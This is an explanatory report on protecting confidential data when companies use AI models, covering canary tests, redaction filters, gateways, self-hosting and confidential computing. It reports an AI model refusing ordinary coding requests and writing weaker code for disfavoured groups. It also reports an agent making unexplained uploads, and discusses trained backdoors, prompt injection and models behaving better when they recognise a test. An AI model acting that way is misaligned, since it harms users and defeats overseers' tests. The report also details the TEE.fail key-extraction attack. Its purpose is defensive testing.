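In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek-R1. It ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the surrounding context, some of which mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. They ran each combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model.

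Without any sensitive words, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of

(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 43 per cent.

In another example, R1 wrote an app for a Uyghur community centre that worked but did not check who was logged in. In about a third of repeated attempts, the app also stored passwords with weak protection or none. A similar request for a football fan club produced much safer code.

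CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, and with a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The clearest difference was that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning and then refused. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

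Finding an effect of this size takes far fewer runs than finding Qwen's upload. A tester needs about 400 programs with the sensitive words and 400 without to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 19 from 27.2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A company could repeat this test on its own tasks in a day or two.

The Tibet figure needs some caution, however, because each version of the context yields only 250 programs (five attempts at each of 50 tasks). If the words had no effect, a rise to 27.2 per cent would still happen by chance a little more than once in 100 tries, so one or two increases that large would be expected among 120 contexts. The wider pattern, especially the refusals, is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

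CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had given certain words negative associations, which affected unrelated work. This is plausible because other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. A researcher writing for Origin notes that Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values", that regulators test models before release, and that R1's censorship persists when people run it offline.

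Earlier CrowdStrike results, reported by The Washington Post in September 2025, support a slightly different reading. The flaw rate in code for industrial control systems rose from 22.8 to 42.1 per cent when the prompt named the Islamic State as the user. Few people would consider that a specifically Chinese political sensitivity, so R1 may write worse code for any group it has learned to treat as objectionable, as a partial refusal. That would still be a serious defect for a Tibetan charity, which would get weaker software without any warning.

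### Why behaviour does not establish intent

CrowdStrike's result is much better evidence of a consistent behaviour than Cohere's, because it has a comparison group and thousands of samples, but it is no better as evidence of a purpose. Somebody who wanted to sabotage Tibetan software could have trained R1 to behave this way, but so could somebody making a clumsy attempt at censorship.

The odds of a back door after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by

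*P*(behaviour if someone planted it) / *P*(behaviour if nobody did).

Suppose a buyer believes that one model in 1,000 has a back door, and that a suspicious upload is twice as likely from such a model as from an honest one. Seeing the upload raises the chance only to about one in 500. The numbers are invented, but they show why comparison models matter. If honest models make similar uploads about as often as back-doored ones, an upload is almost no evidence of intent.

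Some observations would raise the ratio a great deal. If a model sent real passwords to a working server that somebody was paying for, and did so only when a particular word appeared, that would be very hard to explain as an accident. Training examples that taught the behaviour, or a message from an employee ordering it, would be stronger evidence still, but no sandbox can produce either. Origin's researcher also looked for public evidence that any state supplies its AI companies with a ready-made back door, and found none.

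A company can act before it knows whether a model has a back door. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next while people investigate, reasoning that an unsafe attempt is proven even though a back door is not. That seems right, since a leaked contract does the same damage whatever the developer intended.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result from a sealed environment is weaker evidence than a suspicious one because rare events take many runs to detect and a back door stays hidden unless the test includes its trigger. That trigger could be any sign that the model is being used in a real company.

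A sealed environment contains many signs that it isn't real. Outside addresses don't respond, the invented contracts name companies with no history, and the passwords open empty accounts. Qwen checked the folder, the programs and the DNS settings, which would have been enough to reveal some of these signs, whatever its reason for checking. A trained back door could follow a simple rule, such as doing nothing when the internet is unreachable.

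Models can also recognise tests without any special training. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so the gap with people has probably narrowed or closed.

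If a model recognises the test in a share *r* of runs and behaves itself in all of those, the number of runs needed rises to about

3 / (*p* × (1 − *r*)).

For a theft that would otherwise happen in one run out of 1,000, that means 3,000 runs if the model never recognises the test and 30,000 if it recognises it nine times out of ten. If the model always recognises the test, no number of runs will be enough.

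Recognizing a test environment might instead make an upload more likely. If Qwen's upload was a habit from training sandboxes, the benchmark's resemblance to one may have triggered it, and the model might do it less often in ordinary use, though nobody has measured this.

Basing the tasks on real work helps here, as it does when testing relays. The recording machine can also imitate the outside websites that the agent would normally reach. The imitation has to be good, because an obvious fake of a familiar page would reveal the test to the model. Even with these measures, the test could still miss a trigger that depends on a date or a particular customer's name.

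## Which controls reduce the exposure, and what does each leave open?

Keeping secrets out of prompts requires less trust than any other control, because a password that never enters a prompt cannot leak from the provider, regardless of the contract terms or whether someone has broken into the servers. But the model needs some confidential text to do its job, and the other controls differ mainly in whom the customer must trust with that text.

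### Taking secrets out before the prompt leaves

A redaction filter scans each prompt for passwords, keys, names and account numbers, and either blocks the prompt or replaces what it finds. In the supplier contract from the opening example, it might change the supplier's name to "Supplier A" and restore the real name in the answer. It has to use the same replacement every time, or the model will treat one supplier as two.

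Access keys are the easiest secrets to find because many have a fixed length and opening letters. Even so, filters miss a good number. In 2023 Basak and colleagues compared nine secret scanners on program code. Gitleaks, which found the most, caught 88 per cent of the secrets, and only 46 per cent of its alarms were real. If it did equally well on prompts, and its misses were independent, a configuration file with five passwords would get through with at least one of them intact

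1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47 per cent

of the time.

Suppose 2,000 employees send 20 prompts a day each, and one prompt in 200 contains a single secret. A filter that catches 88 per cent of secrets stops 176 of the 200 sent each day and misses 24. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 39,800 prompts, employees see 398 false alarms a day, more than twice the 176 correct ones. Employees whose work is blocked that often will soon look for a way around the filter.

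Prices and contract terms are even harder to filter, because they look like ordinary text and the model often needs them to answer. If a filter removes the price from a question about whether the price is too high, the model can't answer the question. The surrounding text may also identify a supplier after the filter has removed its name.

Companies can run the filter on employees' laptops or at the gateway. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, argues for the laptop because a customer controls only the first step a prompt takes. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells such a filter, but the argument holds if an outside vendor owns the gateway, since that vendor would otherwise receive any secret in the prompt. A laptop filter covers only the programs it connects to, so it doesn't protect text that an employee pastes into an unsupported app. Large companies may want both filters.

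For agents, keeping passwords out of the model's reach is better than searching for them afterwards. The agent writes a request without a password, and a separate program adds the password as the request is sent. The model therefore can't repeat the password, though it can still misuse the access.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway that filters every prompt has access to all of them and to the keys to the company's AI accounts. Microsoft investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. The attackers probably got in through known flaws in the software. They read the running program's settings, which contained the provider keys, the gateway's master key and a database password. They then used that password to copy the gateway's records of models and users' keys. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

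Microsoft's account mentions no stolen prompts, but the database could have contained prompts too if the administrators had turned on text storage. A stolen provider key may also give access to files that the company has uploaded to the provider. In another case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a document-search program, so that it copied each new provider key as someone entered it. Replacing the keys would not have helped until someone removed the alteration.

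Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as strictly as their most sensitive password stores. They should keep the management pages off the public internet, give each team its own key with a spending limit, and hold the provider keys in a separate secret store. They should also block all outgoing connections except those to approved providers. The LiteLLM attackers tried three transfer programs in turn, so blocking only one would have achieved little.

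### Fixing the provider and knowing the models

An aggregator that picks the cheapest provider for each request may send a company's prompts to ten firms in a month. Fixing one provider does not necessarily reduce the number of prompts that leak. If all ten firms are equally likely to suffer a breach, the expected loss is the same, because each holds only a tenth of the traffic. But a secret that appears in every request, such as the standing instructions, is exposed to all ten. If each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

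1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

A fixed provider is also much easier to test. If the company sends 300 canaries to one provider and gets no hits, it can say that someone uses the bait in less than about 1 per cent of requests. If it spreads the same canaries over ten providers, each receives only 30, and no hits would put the limit at about 10 per cent for each provider.

Even when a customer specifies a provider, that provider can send requests to another firm's machines, as customers of the hosts that forwarded requests to MiniMax discovered. The contract should therefore forbid forwarding without consent and require the provider to name every firm that receives readable prompts, including model hosts as well as subprocessors. It should also give the customer time to leave before a new firm starts receiving prompts. A customer can also ask for written permission to send canaries, a record of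 which firm processed each request, and notice of a suspected breach as soon as an outsider makes a credible report.

Notification and audit clauses help only when the provider has noticed or recorded the problem. The three breached providers that Moore found did not know they had been breached until Dragos told them.

None of these controls work for a model the company doesn't know it uses. Gateway logs show only approved traffic. To find other use, a security team can search the network's address lookups for AI services, check expense claims for subscriptions, and ask software suppliers which models their products call. Asking suppliers matters because a product's name may not show which model it uses. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. An inventory should list each model's version, host and contract, the kinds of data it receives, and the tools it can use. Blocking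 unlisted AI services on the company network makes the inventory more reliable, but an employee can still photograph a document and send it to one of those services from a phone.

### Running the model in-house

If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider receives its prompts. The company is therefore not exposed to a provider's retention terms, thefts from the provider or court orders served on the provider. It also avoids relays and the risk that a host secretly substitutes another model. The company has to trust the weights, the serving software and its own administrators.

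The hardware depends mostly on traffic and model size. The 40,000 prompts a day in the earlier example, spread over eight hours, come to

40,000 / 28,800 ≈ 1.4 requests per second.

If peak demand is three times the average, the machines must handle about 4.2 requests per second. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured about one request per second from a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), running Qwen3-30B-A3B. A company with similar prompts would need five GPUs. At roughly $30,000 each, a typical price in 2025, they would cost about $150,000. Servers, networking and spares could easily double that, and the engineers who maintain them may cost more each year than the hardware. GPU prices change quickly, so this is only a rough estimate, and a buyer would need a current quote.

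Larger models need more memory. Weights take up about

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

bytes, so a model with 229 billion parameters at four bits each needs about 115 gigabytes before it has read a single prompt. An H100 has 80. In 2024 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, put the price of a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation at $30,000 to $40,000, so four of them would cost $120,000 to $160,000.

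An enterprise can rent the GPUs instead of buying them. At $3 an hour per GPU, a fairly common rate in 2025, running five H100s all year costs about $131,000. But the cloud company controls the machines, so a rented server is only partly in-house.

#### Closing the exits

A model server needs very few outside connections. The company can download the weights on a separate machine, check them and copy them to the server, then use egress control to block all other outbound traffic, including address lookups.

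The rule is harder to set for agents, which may need to install software or read websites. Data can leave through any permitted address. EchoLeak sent data through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted, and an agent allowed to use a public code-sharing site can upload a contract there as easily as it downloads a program. A company can reduce this risk by keeping an internal copy of the software agents need and permitting downloads only from there, so that they never contact the public site.

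#### Signed model files

A signature lets the customer check that nobody has changed the weights since the publisher signed them. The publisher computes a hash, a kind of checksum, for every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

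Many publishers still do not sign their models. A company can scan the weights and read any custom code, then sign the copy it has approved and set its servers to load only that copy. This would stop an intruder from quietly replacing the model later, but it would not reveal a back door that the publisher trained into the original.

#### Giving agents less to steal

A trained back door or a prompt injection can do only what the agent's permissions allow. An agent that summarises contracts needs to read one folder, so it shouldn't have access to the mail server or a developer's access keys. Its credentials should cover only the current task and expire when the task ends. If an agent must both read outside material and send something out, a person can approve what it sends. In JFrog's tests, this approval was enough to stop the password-stealing model.

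Approval works less well when the agent asks for it 50 times a day. These controls also do not prevent a model from writing insecure code or hiding a secret in an answer that the company publishes. Prompts can also leak through the company's own logs and staff, and a court can order the company to hand over whatever it has kept.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to give customers who use somebody else's machines some of the protection they would have on their own. The operator supplies the hardware and electricity but should not be able to read the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the components of such a system for a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs.

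The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the server. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. The GPU also starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe data in a Blackwell GPU's memory as encrypted. On the older H100, NVIDIA blocks outside access to the GPU's memory instead of encrypting it.

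As the software loads, the hardware measures it. It starts with a number *m* and, for each component, replaces it with

*m*′ = *H*(*m*, *H*(component)),

where *H* is a hash function. Changing one byte of one component changes the final number, as does loading the components in a different order. The processor signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own.

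The customer's software then checks these reports through remote attestation, which Xie and colleagues used to protect an intermediary. It sends the machine a new random number to include in the report, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. It verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the value for software the customer has approved. The report also contains a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the confidential machine.

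If everything matches, the customer's software picks a random key *k*, encrypts the prompt with *k*, and encrypts *k* with the machine's public key. Only the measured software can recover *k* and read the prompt. If the operator has changed the software, the comparison fails and the customer's software does not send the supplier contract. A secret order to start saving prompts is also harder to carry out, because the operator would have to load new software, which the customer's check would reject.

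### Apple's servers and a commercial service

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. In 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promised that nobody but the user, not even Apple, could read the data. According to Apple documentation quoted on the German site ComputerBase, the phone encrypts the request's key only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple cannot remove an entry from that log without detection, so a release built to spy on one user would leave a public trace.

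The security firm Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) welcomed the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute but noted that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, so users relied on Apple's hardware to attest to Apple's software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an arrangement that partly addresses this. In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for any part that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system and publishes the programs for outsiders to inspect.

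A dishonest vendor would now need another vendor's help, but Apple still approves all the software its devices accept. The platform also depends on sound engineering from more companies, including Intel and NVIDIA, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), of Google, credit as partners. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer of 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to operate alongside Google's.

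A business cannot rent PCC for its own models. Privatemode, from the German company Edgeless Systems, sells a comparable service with open-weight models. The customer runs a small program that checks the servers' attestation and encrypts each prompt before it leaves the customer's own network. Edgeless publishes source code, which lets a customer work out what the servers should be running, but a customer that accepts each new measurement from Edgeless without checking it still has to trust Edgeless.

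Companies that want to choose their own software can rent confidential machines. InfoQ reports that Google has offered a version with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in preview, and that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independently of Google. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes a newer option from November 2026, Google's TPU 8tx, which pairs Google's AI chip with AMD processors.

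### What the protection costs

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s lost 4 to 8 per cent of their throughput in confidential mode, with smaller losses for larger inputs and batches. In Wang and colleagues' test on a Google Cloud machine, throughput fell by about 15 per cent for a small Mistral model and 17 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the loss by the lower, confidential speed. The higher figures are the useful ones for a buyer because they show how much extra capacity would make up for the loss. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

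Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode reduces performance on Blackwell GPUs by only 1 to 3 per cent with careful tuning, but by 30 to 40 per cent with some ordinary configurations. The difference comes mostly from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode, and a model may need hundreds of them for every token. In a test with about 181 commands per step, the work took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as it did without it. When the software recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a batch, the work took only 1.04 times as long.

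They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low numbers, but they changed only the confidential setting between runs on the same machine. A buyer who hasn't tuned the software should probably plan for the 15 to 25 per cent spare capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend. At that level, cost is no longer a strong reason to refuse confidential computing for sensitive work.

### Opening the server

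The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how to steal the signing keys that attestation depends on. They placed a small circuit board between a server and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

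The encryption has a flaw that made this worthwhile. The same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When the processor signs a report, it uses a secret one-time number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, reading an entry from a table for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the encrypted table, matched each later read to an entry, and pieced *k* together. If each entry represents four bits, 64 reads reveal a 256-bit number. The signature itself consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and anyone who also has *k* can calculate the permanent signing key:

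*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*,

where *h* is the hash of the signed message and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number.

With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, and ran a chatbot's front end without protection while it passed the check. A customer would have seen a successful attestation and sent the prompt to an ordinary server.

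The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. AMD offers no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product's protections. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and told the researchers that a software update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. Battering RAM, a separate attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module costing less than 50 euros. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

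Intel and AMD's position is consistent, since they have long described these limits. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. The technology protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but it is much weaker against an operator who is willing to open the server or is ordered to by a government.

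A single stolen key also endangers customers of other data centres. If a customer's software accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and impersonate a protected server. The software should therefore accept only specific processors in physically secure buildings. Intel (2025) says operators can prove which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates, and Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose.

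### Attested software can still be harmful

Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that the software is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code and look for mistakes.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that prepares a server in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as it starts. The program unpacked files without properly checking where they would go, so an attacker who controlled the set-up could write to protected parts of the system. A function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty. In a test copy of the server, Sentry's researcher used the flaw to redirect operating data about the model's requests to an outside machine. A phone's check of the software's measurement would still have passed, because the flaw was in the software Apple had published.

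MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes the danger in milder terms: an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. The researcher found it using a test environment that Apple provides, which is a fairly good sign of Apple's openness. Customers are less likely to get such help with the GPU side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Zhongshu Gu and colleagues, describes NVIDIA's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

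A server often loads model weights from a disk after the measured software has started, so the measurement covers them only if that software checks their hash. Even then, the customer learns only which weights are running, not how they behave. A model with a back door trained into it would still pass attestation, and could send data out through any tool the customer gave it. Apple adds a conventional audit of the system that sets up its servers, which covers staff procedures that a hash cannot measure.

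### Keys that protect only stored copies

Some providers let customers manage the encryption keys for stored data. The provider encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key in the customer's key service. To read the file, the provider asks that service to decrypt the data key. The customer can see each request and withdraw permission, after which the stored copies become unreadable.

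Encrypting stored data with keys the customer holds protects against a stolen disk and lets the customer cut off access when a contract ends. But an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. The prompt arrives in readable form, or the provider decrypts it, and it stays readable in memory while the model runs. An intruder who copies requests as they arrive, as one attacker apparently did to Dragos's prompts, doesn't need the stored files. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer also holds the keys, but automated systems still read the traffic.

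A court order can also compel a provider to decrypt stored text protected by customer-managed keys, as long as the customer still permits the provider to use them. Withdrawing permission would protect the text but would usually also stop the service, and a customer who doesn't know about the order has no reason to withdraw it. To hide prompts during processing, the customer needs either confidential computing or its own machines.

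### Matching controls to routes

No control covers every route, so a company has to combine several. The tests in this table can reveal some failures, and the last column lists the exposure that remains even if the company applies the control properly.

| Route | Test | Control | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention under the provider's terms | Compare the features in use with the provider's eligibility table | Redaction and zero data retention (ZDR) | Flagged content, and deletion that the customer cannot observe |
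| Court or government order to the provider | None from outside | Storing less, or self-hosting | Orders to the company itself |
| Theft or copying by a provider or relay | Canary credentials and links | Redaction, a fixed provider or confidential computing | Readers who never use the bait, and physical attacks |
| Substituted model or altered answers | Comparison with a trusted copy or the developer's API | Buying from the developer, or attestation | Occasional or very similar substitutes |
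| Prompt injection | Harmless planted instructions with a canary link | Egress control and fewer permissions | Data sent to a permitted address |
| Software flaws | Tests with two accounts, and a test image in the log viewer | Prompt updates and separate caches | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Trained back door | A weight scan and tasks in a sealed environment | Egress control and least privilege | Untested triggers, and secrets hidden in answers |
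| Malicious code in model files | A file scan and a code review | Safetensors and a signed copy | Flaws in the program that loads the file |

### A test programme for 2,000 staff

Calder Freight, an invented transport company, has 2,000 employees. They send 40,000 prompts each working day to one closed model through a gateway that Calder runs. Calder buys access directly from the model's developer, with zero data retention (ZDR). Its 150 programmers also give about 3,000 tasks a day to a coding agent that uses an open-weight model on Calder's servers.

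The security team writes down sample sizes and alarm thresholds before testing. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to explain away an awkward result, or to keep testing until something odd turns up.

| Test | Sample | Frequency | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake secrets sent through the redaction filter | 300 | Monthly | 48 or more missed |
| Canary prompts sent to the closed model | 12 | Every working day | Any use of a key, or any unexplained visit to a link |
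| Answers through the gateway and by direct connection | 25 prompts, 10 answers each way | Monthly | Failure of the test and an immediate retest |
| Planted instructions in test files | 300 attempts | Quarterly and after adding a tool | Any visit to the canary link |
| Signature on the self-hosted model | Every file | Each time the server loads it | Any mismatch |
| Attempted connection from the model server to an outside test address | Every type of traffic | Daily | Any success |
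| Agent tasks in a sealed environment | 3,000 each for the new and current model | Before each model change | Any unexplained connection during an offline task |
| Blocked connections in live use | All | Continuously | Ten or more unexplained in a week, or any containing a planted secret |

An initial trial with 1,000 fake secrets showed that Calder's filter misses 12 per cent. In a monthly sample of 300, it should therefore miss about 36, with a standard deviation of

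√(300 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 5.6.

The threshold of 48 is about two standard deviations above that, so the alarm will sound by chance in about 2 per cent of months. A sudden rise probably means someone changed a rule or a supplier introduced a new key format. Calder tests its own key formats separately and treats a single miss there as a fault.

Each canary prompt contains a fake AWS key and a private link that appear nowhere else. Over 250 working days, 12 a day comes to 3,000, enough for a 95 per cent chance of a hit if someone acts on 0.1 per cent of requests. The team sends them at random times through the working day. If a thief copied all the traffic during a single hour of an eight-hour day, the chance that at least one canary was in it would be

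1 − (7/8)¹² ≈ 80 per cent.

A canary key would reveal a theft only if the thief tried to use it. Calder watches each canary for at least 90 days because Dragos recorded a visit to a link more than two months after the prompt was sent. Calder also keeps 300 unsent links for comparison.

Calder compares answers using Gao and colleagues' two-sample test, which wrongly fails 5 per cent of unaltered models. Run monthly, the test would have a 46 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second failure with fresh answers cuts that chance to about 3 per cent but, at the detection rate in their simulations, would catch only about six in ten altered models. Since Calder buys directly from the developer, it is mainly checking that nobody has tampered with its own gateway.

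As with canaries, if all 300 attempts failed, similar attacks would probably succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The team rewrites the planted instructions each quarter.

The sealed test of 3,000 tasks has a 95 per cent chance of revealing something the model does once in 1,000 tasks, but it would be a poor way to find anything as rare as the Qwen upload that Cohere recorded. At 20 calls per task, the test makes 60,000 calls, which gives a 45 per cent chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 100,000 calls. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 300,000 calls. Calder's programmers make 60,000 calls every working day, so the record of blocked connections covers 300,000 within a week, under real conditions that may include a trigger the test lacked. Calder should therefore spend more effort on reading that record than on enlarging the sealed test.

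The live system produces about four unexplained blocked connections in a normal week, mostly from software checking for updates. If these arrive at random, ten or more will occur in a little under 1 per cent of weeks. Together, the three tests with statistical thresholds should produce fewer than one false alarm a year, so the team will have time to investigate each one properly.

#### When an alarm sounds

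If somebody uses a canary key even once, then within an hour Calder stops sending confidential material to the closed model and moves urgent work to its own model. It also changes the real passwords that may have been sent the same way, starting with those that open customer data, and tells the provider the exact time of the request.

The team then sends 100 new canaries, half through the gateway and half by direct connection from a separate account. Hits from only the gateway half would point to Calder's own systems, while hits from both halves would point to the provider. If there are no hits, the thief may have left or be copying traffic only in bursts, so the provider's own investigation matters more than the lack of hits.

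A visit to a link requires a slower response. The team first checks the unsent links and looks for an innocent cause, such as Calder's own security software. If it finds none, it treats every private link in recent prompts as public and asks the provider for an explanation.

When the self-hosted model tries to contact an unknown address, Calder removes the agent's network tools and keeps the logs. It repeats the task with both the new and the previous model. Programmers can keep using the model for work that needs no outside connection.

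Calder restores normal service only after someone has found and fixed the cause and 300 more canaries, spread over at least a month, have drawn no hits. If the provider cannot explain what happened, Calder permanently moves the confidential work elsewhere.
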